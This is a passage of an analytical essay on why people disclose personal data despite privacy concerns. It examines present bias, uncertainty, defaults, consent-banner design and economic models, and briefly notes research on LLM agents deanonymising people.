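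They measure damage by a person's long-run view, which has no present bias (β = 1), though economists have not agreed on how to measure it. They accept that naive people might learn from experience but suspect that the lesson often fails to stick. For example, most people know they are too optimistic about finishing projects on time, yet are still too optimistic about the current one. They think people are probably partly naive. Some people pay for alcohol clinics, which suggests that they foresee temptation, but many keep expecting more willpower tomorrow.

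Acquisti concludes that even a risk people see as very large may fail to deter them. The formula does not support this for a single choice, since a person with β at ½ protects herself whenever the harm is more than twice the effort. The conclusion is much stronger when she can keep postponing, because each day she weighs the effort against only one more day of risk.

Acquisti also suggests that sophisticated people may give up early. A privacy advocate who knows she will not keep up perfect protection may see little point in starting. This could explain why the most worried shoppers in the Berlin experiment still told the sales assistant so much, but it is a guess, since the experiment did not measure present bias or what shoppers expected of themselves.

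### How small disclosures add up

In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) modelled people who repeatedly make the same kind of choice, and showed that individually minor errors can add up to a large loss. Suppose each personality quiz gives a user fun worth 7 now and exposes data with an expected later harm of 10. With β at 0.6, the harm feels like 6, so she takes the quiz and loses 3 overall, or 300 after a hundred quizzes. If asked in advance whether she wanted a hundred quizzes over the coming year, she would have compared 700 with 1,000 and said no.

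Several disclosures together can also do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. Acquisti explains this with the anonymity set, the group of people among whom someone cannot be told apart. Suppose a user posts anonymously in a city of a million people, and each fact she mentions, such as her line of work or her dog's breed, is true of one resident in ten and unrelated to the others. One fact leaves 100,000 people she could be, five leave ten, and the sixth leaves only her. No single fact seems risky, but giving all six on one form would in effect give away her name.

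Even without present bias, a person who judges each fact by itself will make this mistake. Acquisti lists trouble with cumulative risk as a separate distortion and compares it to smoking. Slovic, who studied teenagers' views of smoking, argues that they see each cigarette as a small risk even when they seem aware of the larger risk of smoking. Present bias adds to the problem by making people give less weight to the harm they do notice.

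Combining scattered facts about a person used to take skill and patience, but AI systems now do much of it. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested AI agents on film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names for its Netflix Prize competition. With the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching method. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes automated attacks in which a language model picks out details from ordinary posts, such as the writer's interests and style, and matches them to a known person. In some tests, the researchers gave an agent only a summary of an online profile and asked who was behind it.

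A detail that was harmless when someone posted it ten years ago may therefore identify her now. In all the beta-delta examples, the person knows h when she chooses, but someone who posted years ago could hardly have known it.

### How strong the bias would have to be

Acquisti says he did not try to choose realistic numbers for his scenarios. They show that a person can want privacy, understand the risk and still fail to act, but not whether people who hand over passwords are like this, or how many are.

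Measured values of β are mostly closer to 1 than those in the examples. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* pools 86 studies and estimates β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) for other rewards. Bias was weaker for effort than for things people consume, and setting up a connection takes effort. With β at 0.75, the user with the inbox would weigh ten minutes of setup against 11.25 and set up the limited connection as planned. She would break her plan only if β were below two-thirds. The loyalty-card shopper would also wait until period 3, as someone with no bias would.

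These averages make it less likely that present bias alone causes large, one-off departures from what people intended. They don't rule present bias out, because some people are surely more biased than average, some plans are so finely balanced that a small bias can reverse them, and very little bias is needed to keep someone postponing a task endlessly.

It is hard to estimate β, the measure of present bias, from privacy behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin pointed out in 2015 that monthly data may reflect 30 daily decisions, each with a small bias. A researcher who treats the month as one decision will find enormous impatience. A researcher who looked only at how much someone had disclosed by the end of a year could make the same mistake.

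A dropped plan by itself is also weak evidence of present bias, because some value of β will fit almost any dropped plan. If the effort k was smaller than the harm h, a β below k/h explains why the person didn't make the effort. To test that explanation, a researcher has to measure β separately or change when the effort and its benefit occur. Acquisti called for experiments that follow people over different periods, and argued that surveys alone could not settle the question.

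Ericson and Laibson list several other theories that predict the same reversal, including models in which resisting a temptation is itself unpleasant and models in which people misjudge lengths of time. They prefer the term "present-focused" for the whole family, because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake. Uncertainty about a risk can also make a consistent person look impatient, which is the basis of Cofone's rival account. One testable difference is that a sophisticated person with present bias may want a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that restricts her own later choices, while someone who is merely unsure of the risk would rather keep her options open.

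## Is it impatience or uncertainty? What the tests show

People give a future event less weight if they dislike waiting for it or doubt that it will happen. A researcher who sees only that someone disclosed personal data cannot tell which reason applied.

### How an unknown risk can look like impatience

Drawing on a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, Cofone imagines a choice between $100 now and $150 in a year from someone who may go bankrupt before paying. If the yearly chance of bankruptcy is known and constant, each year of delay reduces the value of the promise by the same proportion, as in exponential discounting. If the chance is unknown, the first years of delay reduce the value by a larger proportion than later years do.

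For example, suppose the $150 would come from a firm that is equally likely to be sound or shaky. A sound firm never fails, while a shaky one has an 80% chance of failing each year. The firm therefore has a 60% chance of surviving the first year (half of 100% plus half of 20%). On average the promise is worth 0.6 × $150 = $90, so even a person who doesn't mind waiting takes the $100 now.

If both payments are moved back a year and the same firm owes both, the $100 is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60. The firm has a 52% chance of lasting two years (half of 100% plus half of 4%), so the $150 is worth $78, and she prefers to wait for it. Like a person with present bias, she looks impatient only when the smaller payment is immediate. But she chooses this way because a firm that survives its first year is probably sound.

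But she will stick to this plan. If the firm is still in business a year later, the chance that it is sound has risen to five in six, and the $150 is worth $130 to her. She therefore keeps waiting, whereas a person with a β below two-thirds and no worries about the firm would take the $100. An unknown risk can explain why someone chooses differently between near and distant payments when asked about both on the same day, but not why she later drops a plan, unless she learns something in the meantime.

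The example also needs to be adapted to privacy, where the risk is suffering a harm rather than losing a reward. Cofone adapts it this way and suggests that people give a vague harm little weight because they find it hard to picture. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because someone who can't tell whether an app is safe could just as reasonably be extra careful.

Learning can explain some dropped plans. Suppose the user with the inbox has given the app her password and plans to switch to the limited connection in the spring. After three months without trouble, she may reasonably think the app is more likely to be safe and decide that switching is no longer worth ten minutes.

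### When people expect the benefits and the losses

The present-bias account assumes that people expect the benefits of an app to arrive before the harm. *It's now or never!* (Lünich, Marcinkowski and Kieslich, 2021) tested this in an online survey of 1,114 German internet users. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about online shopping, online political participation or self-tracking (using digital tools to record one's health, exercise and habits). Respondents rated how useful and how harmful the activity was to them, then said when the benefit and the harm would occur, on a scale from 1 ("today") to 7 ("far away future"), with "never" scored as 8.

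| Activity | Average timing of benefits | Average timing of losses | Link between later benefits and their size | Link between later losses and their size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 3.51 | 4.76 | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Political participation | 4.52 | 4.96 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| Self-tracking | 4.59 | 4.76 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

On average, people expected the benefits of shopping and political participation to come before the losses. For self-tracking, the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance, perhaps because getting fitter takes time. People did not seem to expect the benefits very soon, though. Even for shopping, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale, although the "never" answers raise it.

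Between a quarter and just over a third of each group expected benefits and losses at the same time. Lünich and colleagues count everyone else, roughly 65% to 75%, as seeing a choice between outcomes at different times, but that figure includes anyone who expected the losses first.

The last two columns show how timing relates to perceived size, on a scale where 0 means no link. The later people expected benefits to come, the smaller they thought those benefits were, and the same was true of losses. The link was stronger for benefits. The results show the link for losses in all three groups, although Lünich and colleagues write in their discussion that it appeared only for self-tracking.

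People who saw larger benefits also used the services more, but the perceived size of the losses did not predict use in any group. For shopping, people who expected the losses later made a larger share of their purchases online, by 1.7 percentage points for each step on the scale. For the other two activities, people who expected the benefits later did fewer of the things on the researchers' list, such as signing petitions or counting steps.

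Lünich and colleagues read these results as a sign of present bias, but they asked each person everything in one sitting, so they cannot show that expecting a loss later makes it seem smaller. Someone who loves online shopping may simply describe its benefits as both large and quick. Part of the link between later losses and smaller ones may also come from the scoring, since a person who expects no loss gets the highest score for delay and will rate the loss as small. They found similar results when they left out the "never" answers, though some effects were no longer significant.

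Even a causal link would not show present bias. Any kind of discounting makes later losses seem smaller, including exponential discounting, which never leads people to reverse a plan. Uncertainty has the same effect if people think a distant harm is less likely to happen. Present bias predicts an especially steep drop in how much a loss matters between now and the near future, and the survey did not test for that.

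### Paying to commit or to keep options open

Cofone tried to separate temptation from uncertainty by looking at what people would pay for. Demand for commitment would suggest temptation, while demand for flexibility, which lets people decide once they know more, would suggest uncertainty.

He recruited 357 people across the United States through the survey company Qualtrics and asked them a few questions about coffee and themselves. As payment, they could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a promotional website. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an e-mail with more details about the website. Either way, the voucher was due a week after that e-mail.

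For the control group, the vouchers were worth the same either way. In another group, waiting took a dollar off both vouchers, so people who waited would choose between $4 and $6. In the remaining group, deciding immediately took a dollar off both. The participants made these choices in the initial survey:

| Group | Private voucher now | Voucher with publication now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
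| No charge (119 people) | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) | 26 (21.8%) |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) | 17 (14.4%) |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) | 73 (60.8%) |

Cofone treats the 17 people who gave up a dollar to wait as having paid for flexibility, and the 12 who took the reduced private voucher as having paid for commitment, because they gave up a dollar to rule out disclosing later. He puts more weight on how the charges changed the share of people who waited. Charging for waiting reduced it from 22% to 14%, which was not statistically significant. Charging for an immediate decision raised it to 61%, which was highly significant. He concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that if they discount future privacy, they do so mainly because of structural uncertainty.

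### Flexibility or an extra dollar

Of 118 people, 17 (14.4%) chose flexibility, while 12 of 120 (10.0%) chose commitment. If both options were equally popular, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten (two-proportion z-test, z = 1.04, p = 0.30). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of commitment to 13 in favour of flexibility. Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small.

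The jump from 22% to 61% is much too large to be chance, but money is a simpler explanation. When deciding immediately cost a dollar, people got a dollar more by waiting, whichever voucher they wanted. The survey even presented the extra dollar as a bonus, saying that the vouchers would "increase to $5 and $7" if participants waited. Someone who cared about neither temptation nor information would have waited for the money.

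A mild dislike of dealing with another e-mail would explain why charging for waiting had so little effect, even if, as Cofone could reply, price alone doesn't. Suppose most people would pay something to avoid that e-mail, but less than a dollar. They would decide immediately when the prices were equal, and wait when waiting paid a dollar more. Charging them for waiting would change nothing, because they already wouldn't wait at equal prices.

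The control group fits this explanation. Those participants faced no penalty for waiting and would have learned more about the website by doing so, yet 78% decided immediately. Cofone recognises that the nuisance of a second decision may have put people off waiting, and argues that this hides some of the value they placed on flexibility. That is possible, but to test it he would have needed a group that would learn nothing new by waiting, and he promised all three groups further details.

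It is also unclear why the 12 people paid for commitment. Another 35 people in their group gave up a dollar to decide immediately and have their details published, when they could have waited and received $7 for the same disclosure. Since they disclosed, they can't have been guarding against a temptation to do so. They probably wanted to get the matter over with, and some of the 12 may have too.

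Counting both sets, 47 of 120 people (39%) gave up a dollar to settle the matter at once, while 14% gave up a dollar to keep it open. When Cofone estimates how much people would pay for flexibility, he leaves out 35 of those 47, so he puts only 10% in the group that would pay a dollar to avoid waiting.

Some participants may also have been confused about the money. The survey text in Cofone's appendix first promises a "$6 or a $9 gift card", then offers the amounts described above.

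### Who would have wanted to commit

Even with a larger sample and a better-balanced price, a lack of demand for commitment would not rule out present bias. As Cofone accepts, naive people will pay for neither commitment nor flexibility, so his test can detect present bias only in people who know they have it.

Those people had little reason to commit in this experiment either. When the second e-mail arrived, the voucher was still a week away, so the extra $2 and the loss of privacy were both in the future and β cancels out. A sophisticated person could see that next week's choice would be no more tempting than today's. To create the temptation that commitment is meant to prevent, Cofone would have had to hand over the voucher as soon as people made the later choice.

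He also chose harmless data because he wanted to measure how much people valued privacy for its own sake. Participants were unlikely to suffer if strangers learned that they drank lattes, and he told them that he would not publish details such as their age or postal code. But his account depends on unknown future harm, and this design removes most of it, so the experiment is a weak test of uncertainty as well as of temptation.

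Cofone has other reasons for doubting the temptation account. He observes that social media users do not usually vow to stop sharing and then fail, as dieters and smokers do. When they complain, they tend to be surprised by how a company used their data rather than ashamed of their weakness. He also cites Pew's 2023 survey, in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. The survey is good evidence that people are unsure of the risk, but they could also be impatient.

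He also limits his claim to the temptation to disclose. He writes that his results do not rule out that people are tempted to use an app that then collects their data under structural uncertainty. This exception applies to the user with the inbox, who wants her email sorted quickly and has no urge to give away her password. Even if the experiment had worked perfectly, it would not have counted against present bias as an explanation of her choice.

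### Whether impatient people take less care

Researchers can also measure how impatient people are and check whether the more impatient ones protect themselves less. Hornsby (2007), in *An Empirical Investigation of The Effects of Discounting on Privacy Related Decisions*, examined how people weigh immediate protection against the long-term cost of losing control of their information. He could not reject the hypothesis that their choices followed a hyperbolic pattern, in which value falls fastest early in a delay, but this does not confirm it. He found no relationship between people's discounting in privacy choices and in other choices, which makes it doubtful that a general measure of impatience would predict privacy behaviour.

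Søgnen, Szekeres and Snekkenes (2024), in *Implementation of Information Security Controls Now or Later*, tested such a prediction with 135 employees of three Norwegian organisations. They measured impatience with three sets of questions. One offered a smaller sum of money tonight or a larger one some weeks later. Another offered a choice between spending some minutes on a security measure immediately and more minutes later. The third offered protection from some cyberattacks immediately or from more attacks after a delay. The employees also reported whether and when they had adopted five precautions, including a password manager and two-factor authentication, which requires a proof of identity in addition to the password.

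None of the three measures significantly predicted the employees' overall score for precautions (the correlations were 0.04, 0.13 and 0.09). A six-question scale of attitudes to security predicted the score much better, accounting for 22% of its variation.

This result has a weakness, which the researchers discovered months later when they asked the organisations about their policies. Two of the three replied, and most of the precautions turned out to be default settings for all employees. An impatient employee whose employer had switched on her screen lock would look as careful as a patient one. More than half of the respondents also worked in IT or information security, so most people in the sample scored highly and there was little variation to explain.

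Most of the employees said they would rather spend less time on security now than more time later. This may not contradict the idea that people put such tasks off, because the questions made the later task much longer. One asked people to choose between 21 minutes immediately and 60 minutes in two weeks. In the beta-delta model with no other discounting, only someone with a β below 0.35 would choose to wait, and typical estimates are far higher. The employees also didn't have to do the work, so choosing the 21 minutes didn't take any of their time.

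Results from other areas suggest that the correlation, if there is one, would be small. For *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?* (2023), Bartels, Li and Bharti surveyed 1,308 Americans twice, about four and a half months apart. They compared people's choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones with 36 self-reported behaviours, from saving for retirement to flossing. Patience was related to about half the behaviours, usually modestly. It ranked in the middle of 16 possible predictors, which included demographic details and psychological scales.

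Bartels and colleagues also asked 55 researchers who study time preference to guess the correlations. Their average guess was only 0.11, and even so they tended to guess too high. If the true correlation between impatience and security behaviour were 0.11, a study of 135 people would detect it only about one time in four. The Norwegian result is therefore good evidence against a strong link but does little to rule out a weak one.

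The use of imaginary money is probably a smaller problem. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compares choices about real and imaginary payments in the laboratory, in the field and online, and finds the same time preferences with both.

Some studies of related traits do find a link with disclosure. Aivazpour and Rao, in *Impulsivity and Information Disclosure* (2019), surveyed 242 people in the United States about their habits and personality. People who tended to act on impulse disclosed more, and this trait also affected how closely disclosure was related to privacy concern. Two other kinds of impulsivity, trouble concentrating and a lack of planning, were not directly linked to disclosure. But acting on impulse is different from present bias. A person with present bias may consider the future harm carefully and still give it too little weight, whereas someone who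 clicks "accept" on impulse may not consider it at all.

The dissertation *The Paradox of Private Information Disclosure* looks at a broader trait, how people habitually think about time. Its three studies, including one of students and one of people who own wearable devices, found that this trait is related to what people disclose online. The dissertation too leaves open whether people reverse their plans when a reward becomes immediate.

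Most measures of impatience don't separate present bias from general impatience. Bartels and colleagues' measure correlated at 0.76 with separate estimates of δ, which describes general patience, but at only 0.37 with estimates of β, which describes present bias. The Norwegian researchers likewise summarised each set of answers in a single number for how steeply a person discounts. Someone with a low δ and a β of 1 would score as very impatient on such measures, yet would never abandon a plan to protect herself. To test whether present bias leads people to give apps their passwords, researchers would need to estimate β from choices about real effort and then observe the same people signing up for a real app.

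## Why small rewards, defaults and a feeling of control raise disclosure

A small change in how a choice is presented can alter what people disclose, even when the data, the reward and the delay stay the same. Present bias can't explain this effect, because it concerns only when costs and benefits arrive.

### How the starting point changes the price

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants offered women entering two clothing shops a gift card for completing a short survey, which was a pretext for handing out the cards. The researchers promised not to link a shopper's name to her purchases with the $10 card, but they would link them with the $12 card.

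Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other by dropping it in a bin and taking a new one. Others chose between the two cards from a written description.

| How the choice began | Women who ended up with the private $10 card |
|---|---|
| Already holding the private card | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Picking from a description, private card first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Picking from a description, private card second | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
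| Already holding the $12 card | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

The difference between the two groups that already held a card is far too large to be due to chance. The effect of the order in the description is less certain (p = 0.056).

A woman holding the private card must decide whether to give up some privacy for $2, which tests what economists call her willingness to accept, while a woman holding the $12 card must decide whether to give up $2 for more privacy, which tests her willingness to pay. Standard economic theory predicts that equal shares of each group will choose privacy, because both groups are choosing between the same two cards. The best-supported explanation for the gap between them is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Switching cards means losing privacy for the first woman and losing $2 for the second.

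To compare this gap with those for other goods, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the private card valued her privacy at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. Under that assumption, the average value was about $1.04 among women who started with the private card and $0.19 among those who started with the other card, a ratio of 5.47. A 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell found an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods.

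That comparison depends heavily on the assumption. If the women who chose the $12 card valued their privacy at $1, which fits their choice just as well, the averages would be $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio only 1.4. The experiment is strong evidence that the starting point matters, but weak evidence that it matters more for privacy than for other things.

It also casts doubt on the common argument that people don't value privacy because they give up data for so little. Just over half of the women who started with privacy turned down $2 for it. If the user with the inbox already had the limited connection, she might well refuse to give the app her password to save a little trouble.

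### Free pizza and a one-euro discount

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first circulated in 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues ran an experiment while thousands of MIT students were receiving digital wallets, which are programs for holding digital currency. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students free pizza in return. Small incentives like this sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

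Any harm from this disclosure fell on the friends, so the pizza result doesn't show how much the students valued their own privacy. The students may also have thought that their friends wouldn't mind an email. Their choice of wallet is better evidence of how they valued their own privacy. Athey and colleagues listed the featured wallets in random order, so some took slightly more effort to find. This small difference affected which wallets students adopted, often contrary to their stated privacy preferences. A wallet's place in the list was unrelated to how private it was, although some students may have taken the top one as a recommendation.

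Both results could still involve present bias, since the pizza is an immediate pleasure and looking further down a list takes immediate effort. In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010) tried to rule out that explanation. They invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two branches of an online shop, with the two order forms side by side. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. The "Frankfurt" branch also required a date of birth and monthly income, while "Cologne" asked for a year of birth and favourite colour. The students paid real money, with a subsidy of €7, and neither branch took longer to use or to deliver.

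When Frankfurt was a euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne.

The first result could be a reasonable trade by students who didn't think it worth a euro to keep their income private. Present bias could also explain it, since the saving was immediate and any harm would come later. Neither explanation works at equal prices, because nobody gained anything by choosing Frankfurt. Yet eight of its 15 customers said afterwards that they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and all 13 who expressed a clear view were dissatisfied with its handling of privacy. The researchers found no sign that these customers had protected themselves by lying. Only one student in the whole experiment left out his income, and the other figures were plausible.

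Beresford and colleagues conclude that either the buyers' stated dissatisfaction is uninformative or their choices don't reveal their preferences. A simpler possibility is that some buyers never compared the forms closely and became annoyed about the income question only when they saw it mentioned in the questionnaire. The sample was also only 32 buyers, so the true share who would choose Cologne at equal prices could be anything from just over a third to just over two-thirds, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for privacy.

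In a 2011 study by Janice Tsai and her co-authors, participants paid moderately more to buy from online merchants with better privacy protection, but only when privacy information was prominent, according to Acquisti and colleagues. In a 2007 version of the work, the extra payment was about $0.60, according to the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The search engine in that experiment showed a coloured privacy rating of up to four stars next to each shop. Participants paid extra for both sensitive and ordinary products.

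Sixty cents is a small premium, and a prominent rating may suggest to shoppers that they ought to care. But Tsai's buyers could compare shops at a glance, whereas the Berlin students had to notice an extra question on a form and work out what might follow from disclosing their income. The contrast fits Marreiros and colleagues' finding about dormant concern, and it means the Berlin result can't show that people are generally unwilling to pay for privacy.

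### Control over release and control over use

For *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked students to fill in a survey for a new campus networking site. The survey had 40 questions, some intrusive, and students could skip any of them. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish a profile containing their answers, and told another 65 that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random.

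The second group ran half the risk of exposure but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues suggest this was because the lottery made students feel less in control.

Students whose profiles might never appear may have disclosed less because filling them in seemed less worthwhile. The researchers reply that the gap was wider for intrusive questions than for harmless ones, and that both groups wrote about the same amount on open-ended questions, which take the most effort. This is a fairly good reply, though students may also have distrusted a site that published people's details by lottery.

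In a second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers also varied the audience, telling some students that only other students could see the site and others that faculty could see it too. Adding faculty to the audience made students answer fewer intrusive questions when publication depended on a lottery, but made much less difference when publication was certain. (The paper calls this smaller effect barely significant, with a p-value of 0.052, but its reported test statistic, 0.864, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.39.) Students also reported more concern about privacy when their profile had only a chance of being published to students than when it was certain to be published to students and faculty.

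Brandimarte and colleagues distinguish between releasing information, other people's access to it and their use of it. The harm comes from use, but people have most control over release. If a screen draws attention to that control, people may forget about the part they can't control. Brandimarte and colleagues compare this to seat belts, which save fewer lives than engineers would expect because people who wear them tend to drive more recklessly.

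A third experiment increased control, whereas the first two had reduced it, so it is more directly relevant to apps that offer pages of privacy settings. According to a summary by the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon (2012), the research showed that users with more privacy controls share more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences.

Sharing more is sometimes reasonable. Someone who can show her photos only to friends has a good reason to post some she would otherwise keep to herself. The danger is greater when a setting controls who sees a post but not what the company running the service does with it.

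### Expecting the harm to happen to others

Optimism bias is people's tendency to think a misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to similar people. The 2010 research presentation *Privacy Behavioral Economics and the Illusion of Control* lists it and overconfidence among the findings of a 2005 study of what people disclose.

A feeling of control can encourage this kind of optimism. Brandimarte and colleagues give the example of people who feel safer driving than flying, although driving is much more dangerous. Because they control the car, they pay too little attention to what other drivers might do. Online, a person may trust her own careful habits and forget that her safety also depends on other people's habits, as it did for 23andMe customers.

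Optimism bias can stop people from planning to protect themselves at all, whereas present bias leads them to abandon a plan they have made. If the user with the inbox thinks fraud is half as likely as it really is, her expected loss seems equivalent to 7.5 minutes instead of 15. That is less than the ten minutes setup takes, so she never plans to do it. She could still sincerely say in a survey that data collection is dangerous, because she believes it is dangerous for other people.

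It is hard to show that a particular person is too optimistic, because some people really do run less risk. Researchers can look for the bias in a group by asking each member to compare her risk with the others'. At most half the group can be at less risk than the median member, so if 80% say they are, many must be wrong. But 80% could correctly say that their risk is below the mean if a few very careless people face most of the danger.

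### How consent screens use these effects

A company that wants data can choose the default settings, the effort each option takes and how much control users seem to have. Many websites use a pop-up called a cookie banner to ask visitors for permission to track them. Cookies are small files that let sites and advertisers recognise a browser. The banner may let visitors accept all cookies with one tap but make them open a settings menu to refuse. Critics call such designs dark patterns. A 2019 study by Utz and colleagues found that 78.5% of cookie banners deliberately obstructed some choices.

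*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) measured how much this matters in everyday browsing. The researchers recruited American internet users who agreed to install a browser extension. For a week, the extension showed them randomly chosen versions of a consent banner when they visited new sites, and carried out their choices wherever it could. It also did this on a set of sites the researchers asked them to visit.

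| Change to the banner | Effect |
|---|---|
| Moving "reject all" behind an extra click | Rejections fell by 17.8% on assigned sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing |
| Putting "accept all" first | Acceptance rose by up to 3.8% |
| Greying out the other options | Acceptance rose by less than 2% |

Extra effort thus mattered much more than colour or order, even though the effort was small. People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a plain banner in ordinary browsing, and having to open the settings menu increased the time needed by more than half. The experiment can't show whether people avoided that effort because of present bias or because they thought the tracking was fairly harmless.

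Even when the banner made refusing as easy as accepting, participants accepted everything in 65% of choices on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing. Manipulative design therefore doesn't explain most of the consent in this experiment. These figures may be higher than for the general public, since people willing to install a researcher's extension probably mind tracking less than most. Design still made individuals less consistent. With the plain banner, 30.8% of participants made different choices on different sites, compared with 68.9% when the design also varied.

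A default applies when the user changes nothing, so it requires no persuasion. In ordinary browsing, closing the cookie banner without choosing was the second most common response, after accepting everything. Of the participants, 52.2% believed that closing the banner rejected the cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. This mistaken belief was reassuring, though it concerned how banners work rather than the participants' own risk of harm.

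*Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices* reports experiments in which changing how the options were framed significantly affected which disclosure settings participants chose. The experiments produced no evidence that participants then made up for overly permissive settings by being more careful about what they revealed about themselves.

### When a company gains from making refusal hard

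A company doesn't always benefit from taking as much data as it can, because people may use a service less if it exposes them more. Abrardi, Cambini and Hoernig (2024) built an economic model of this trade-off in *"I don't care about cookies!" Data disclosure and time-inconsistent users*. In the model, the company earns money from people using its service and from passing their data to others. People enjoy the service immediately and suffer the loss of privacy later.

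If someone uses the service by an amount x, between 0 and 1, her enjoyment is x(2 − x). The company shares a fraction d of the data she produces, and she later suffers a loss of c × d × x, where c is the harm from each unit of shared data. While using the service, she counts only a fraction β of that loss, so the amount of use that seems best to her is

x = 1 − βcd/2

The more data the company shares, the less she uses the service. But if β is low, she hardly cuts back, so the company can share more without losing much business.

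As an invented example, suppose c is 1 and the company earns 4 from each unit of use and 3 from each unit of data it shares. The company makes the most money by sharing a third of users' data if they have no present bias, two-thirds if β is 0.75, and all of it if β is 0.6.

This restraint depends on users knowing how much the company shares. A driver unaware of the OnStar sales had no reason to switch the feature off, so a company that sells data secretly need not fear losing business until someone finds out.

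A consent rule lets users set the level of sharing instead, but refusing takes some effort. Abrardi and colleagues show that users in the model then share either everything or nothing. Someone who shares a lot uses the service less, so each further increase in sharing harms her less than the one before. The table continues the example and gives each user's enjoyment minus both her effort and her full later loss of privacy.

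| Users | Company decides | Users decide, refusing costs 0.2 | Users decide, refusing costs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Present bias (β = 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

When refusing is easy, everyone refuses, and the rule helps users with present bias most because the company would otherwise have shared all their data. When refusing is hard, everyone accepts, so the rule does nothing for users with present bias. It harms the other users, because without it the company would have shared only a third of their data.

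If the company can also design the consent form, it will make refusing hard for present-biased users, who most need refusing to be easy. When users are present-biased (β = 0.6), the company earns 4.9 per user if everyone accepts and 4 if everyone refuses. Without present bias, it earns 3.5 if they accept and 4 if they refuse, so it prefers a simple form. Abrardi and colleagues add that a rule can help users and still reduce the sum of their benefits and companies' profits, because shared data is valuable to advertisers and others.

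The model also suggests why a company might offer voluntary limits on use, such as Facebook's time limits. In the example with β at 0.6, naive users refuse to share only if refusing costs less than 0.75, while sophisticated users refuse at costs up to 0.79 because they know they would overuse the service and expose more data than they meant to.

Suppose refusing to share data reduces a user's benefit by 0.77. A sophisticated user refuses, is left with a benefit of 0.23 and earns the company 4. If the company offers to cap her use at 0.64, the cap acts as a commitment device that protects her from overuse. She then does very slightly better by sharing everything, and the company earns more, 7 × 0.64 or 4.48, because she is willing to share her data. Naive users ignore the offer because they expect to use the service less than the cap allows anyway.

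This works only if the burden of refusing falls between the two groups' limits, here 0.75 and 0.79. A company free to design its own consent form would never choose a burden in that range, so the cap raises a company's income only where something else, such as a regulation, has fixed the burden there. If the company sets the level of sharing itself, a cap would reduce its income.

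## The immediate reward of sharing on social media and with chatbots

The user with the inbox gives up her password only to get her e-mail sorted. If the limited connection were just as quick to set up, she could have the same benefit and keep her password to herself. But when someone posts a holiday photo or tells a chatbot about her divorce, the reward comes from other people seeing the photo or from getting an answer about the divorce. She can choose a smaller audience or leave out her name, but she has to disclose something to get that reward.

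### What people get from disclosing

Voice assistants are a good example of people giving up data in exchange for a service. In *From Framework to Practice*, Campbell, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 who had used a voice assistant in the past month. They asked about mostly practical benefits, such as saving time and effort. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated these benefits at 3.00 on average and the privacy risks at 3.61. Few of them would lose anything if an assistant could set a timer without sending a recording of their voice to a company.

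The rewards of social media are harder to measure, partly because people don't like to admit to some of them. Acquisti and Gross (2006), in *Imagined Communities*, surveyed students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University about Facebook, which then served only colleges and high schools. Members said the site was useful for finding classmates and for being easy to contact, and most denied using it to find dates, become popular or show off. But when they were asked what other members used it for, all three were popular answers. Members said they put more information on their profiles mainly because it was fun and because they wanted to reveal enough for themselves and others to benefit from the site.

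Some of these rewards come faster than others. A person who vents her anger in a post feels relief as she writes it, but she may have to wait until the next day for sympathy. The difference in timing matters in the beta-delta model because β discounts tomorrow's sympathy as well as later harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two posts each carry an expected later harm of 6. One is a rant that gives its writer relief worth 4 immediately, and the other is a risky joke that will bring her laughs worth 4 tomorrow. With β at 0.6 and no other discounting, the harm feels like 3.6. She posts the rant because the immediate relief still feels like 4, but she doesn't post the joke because tomorrow's laughs feel like only 2.4. Present bias therefore explains venting better than attention-seeking, unless replies come soon enough to count as immediate, and the formula doesn't define how soon that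 is.

A chatbot shortens the wait. It produces an answer within seconds at three in the morning, when a friend would be asleep.

### Worried students who joined anyway

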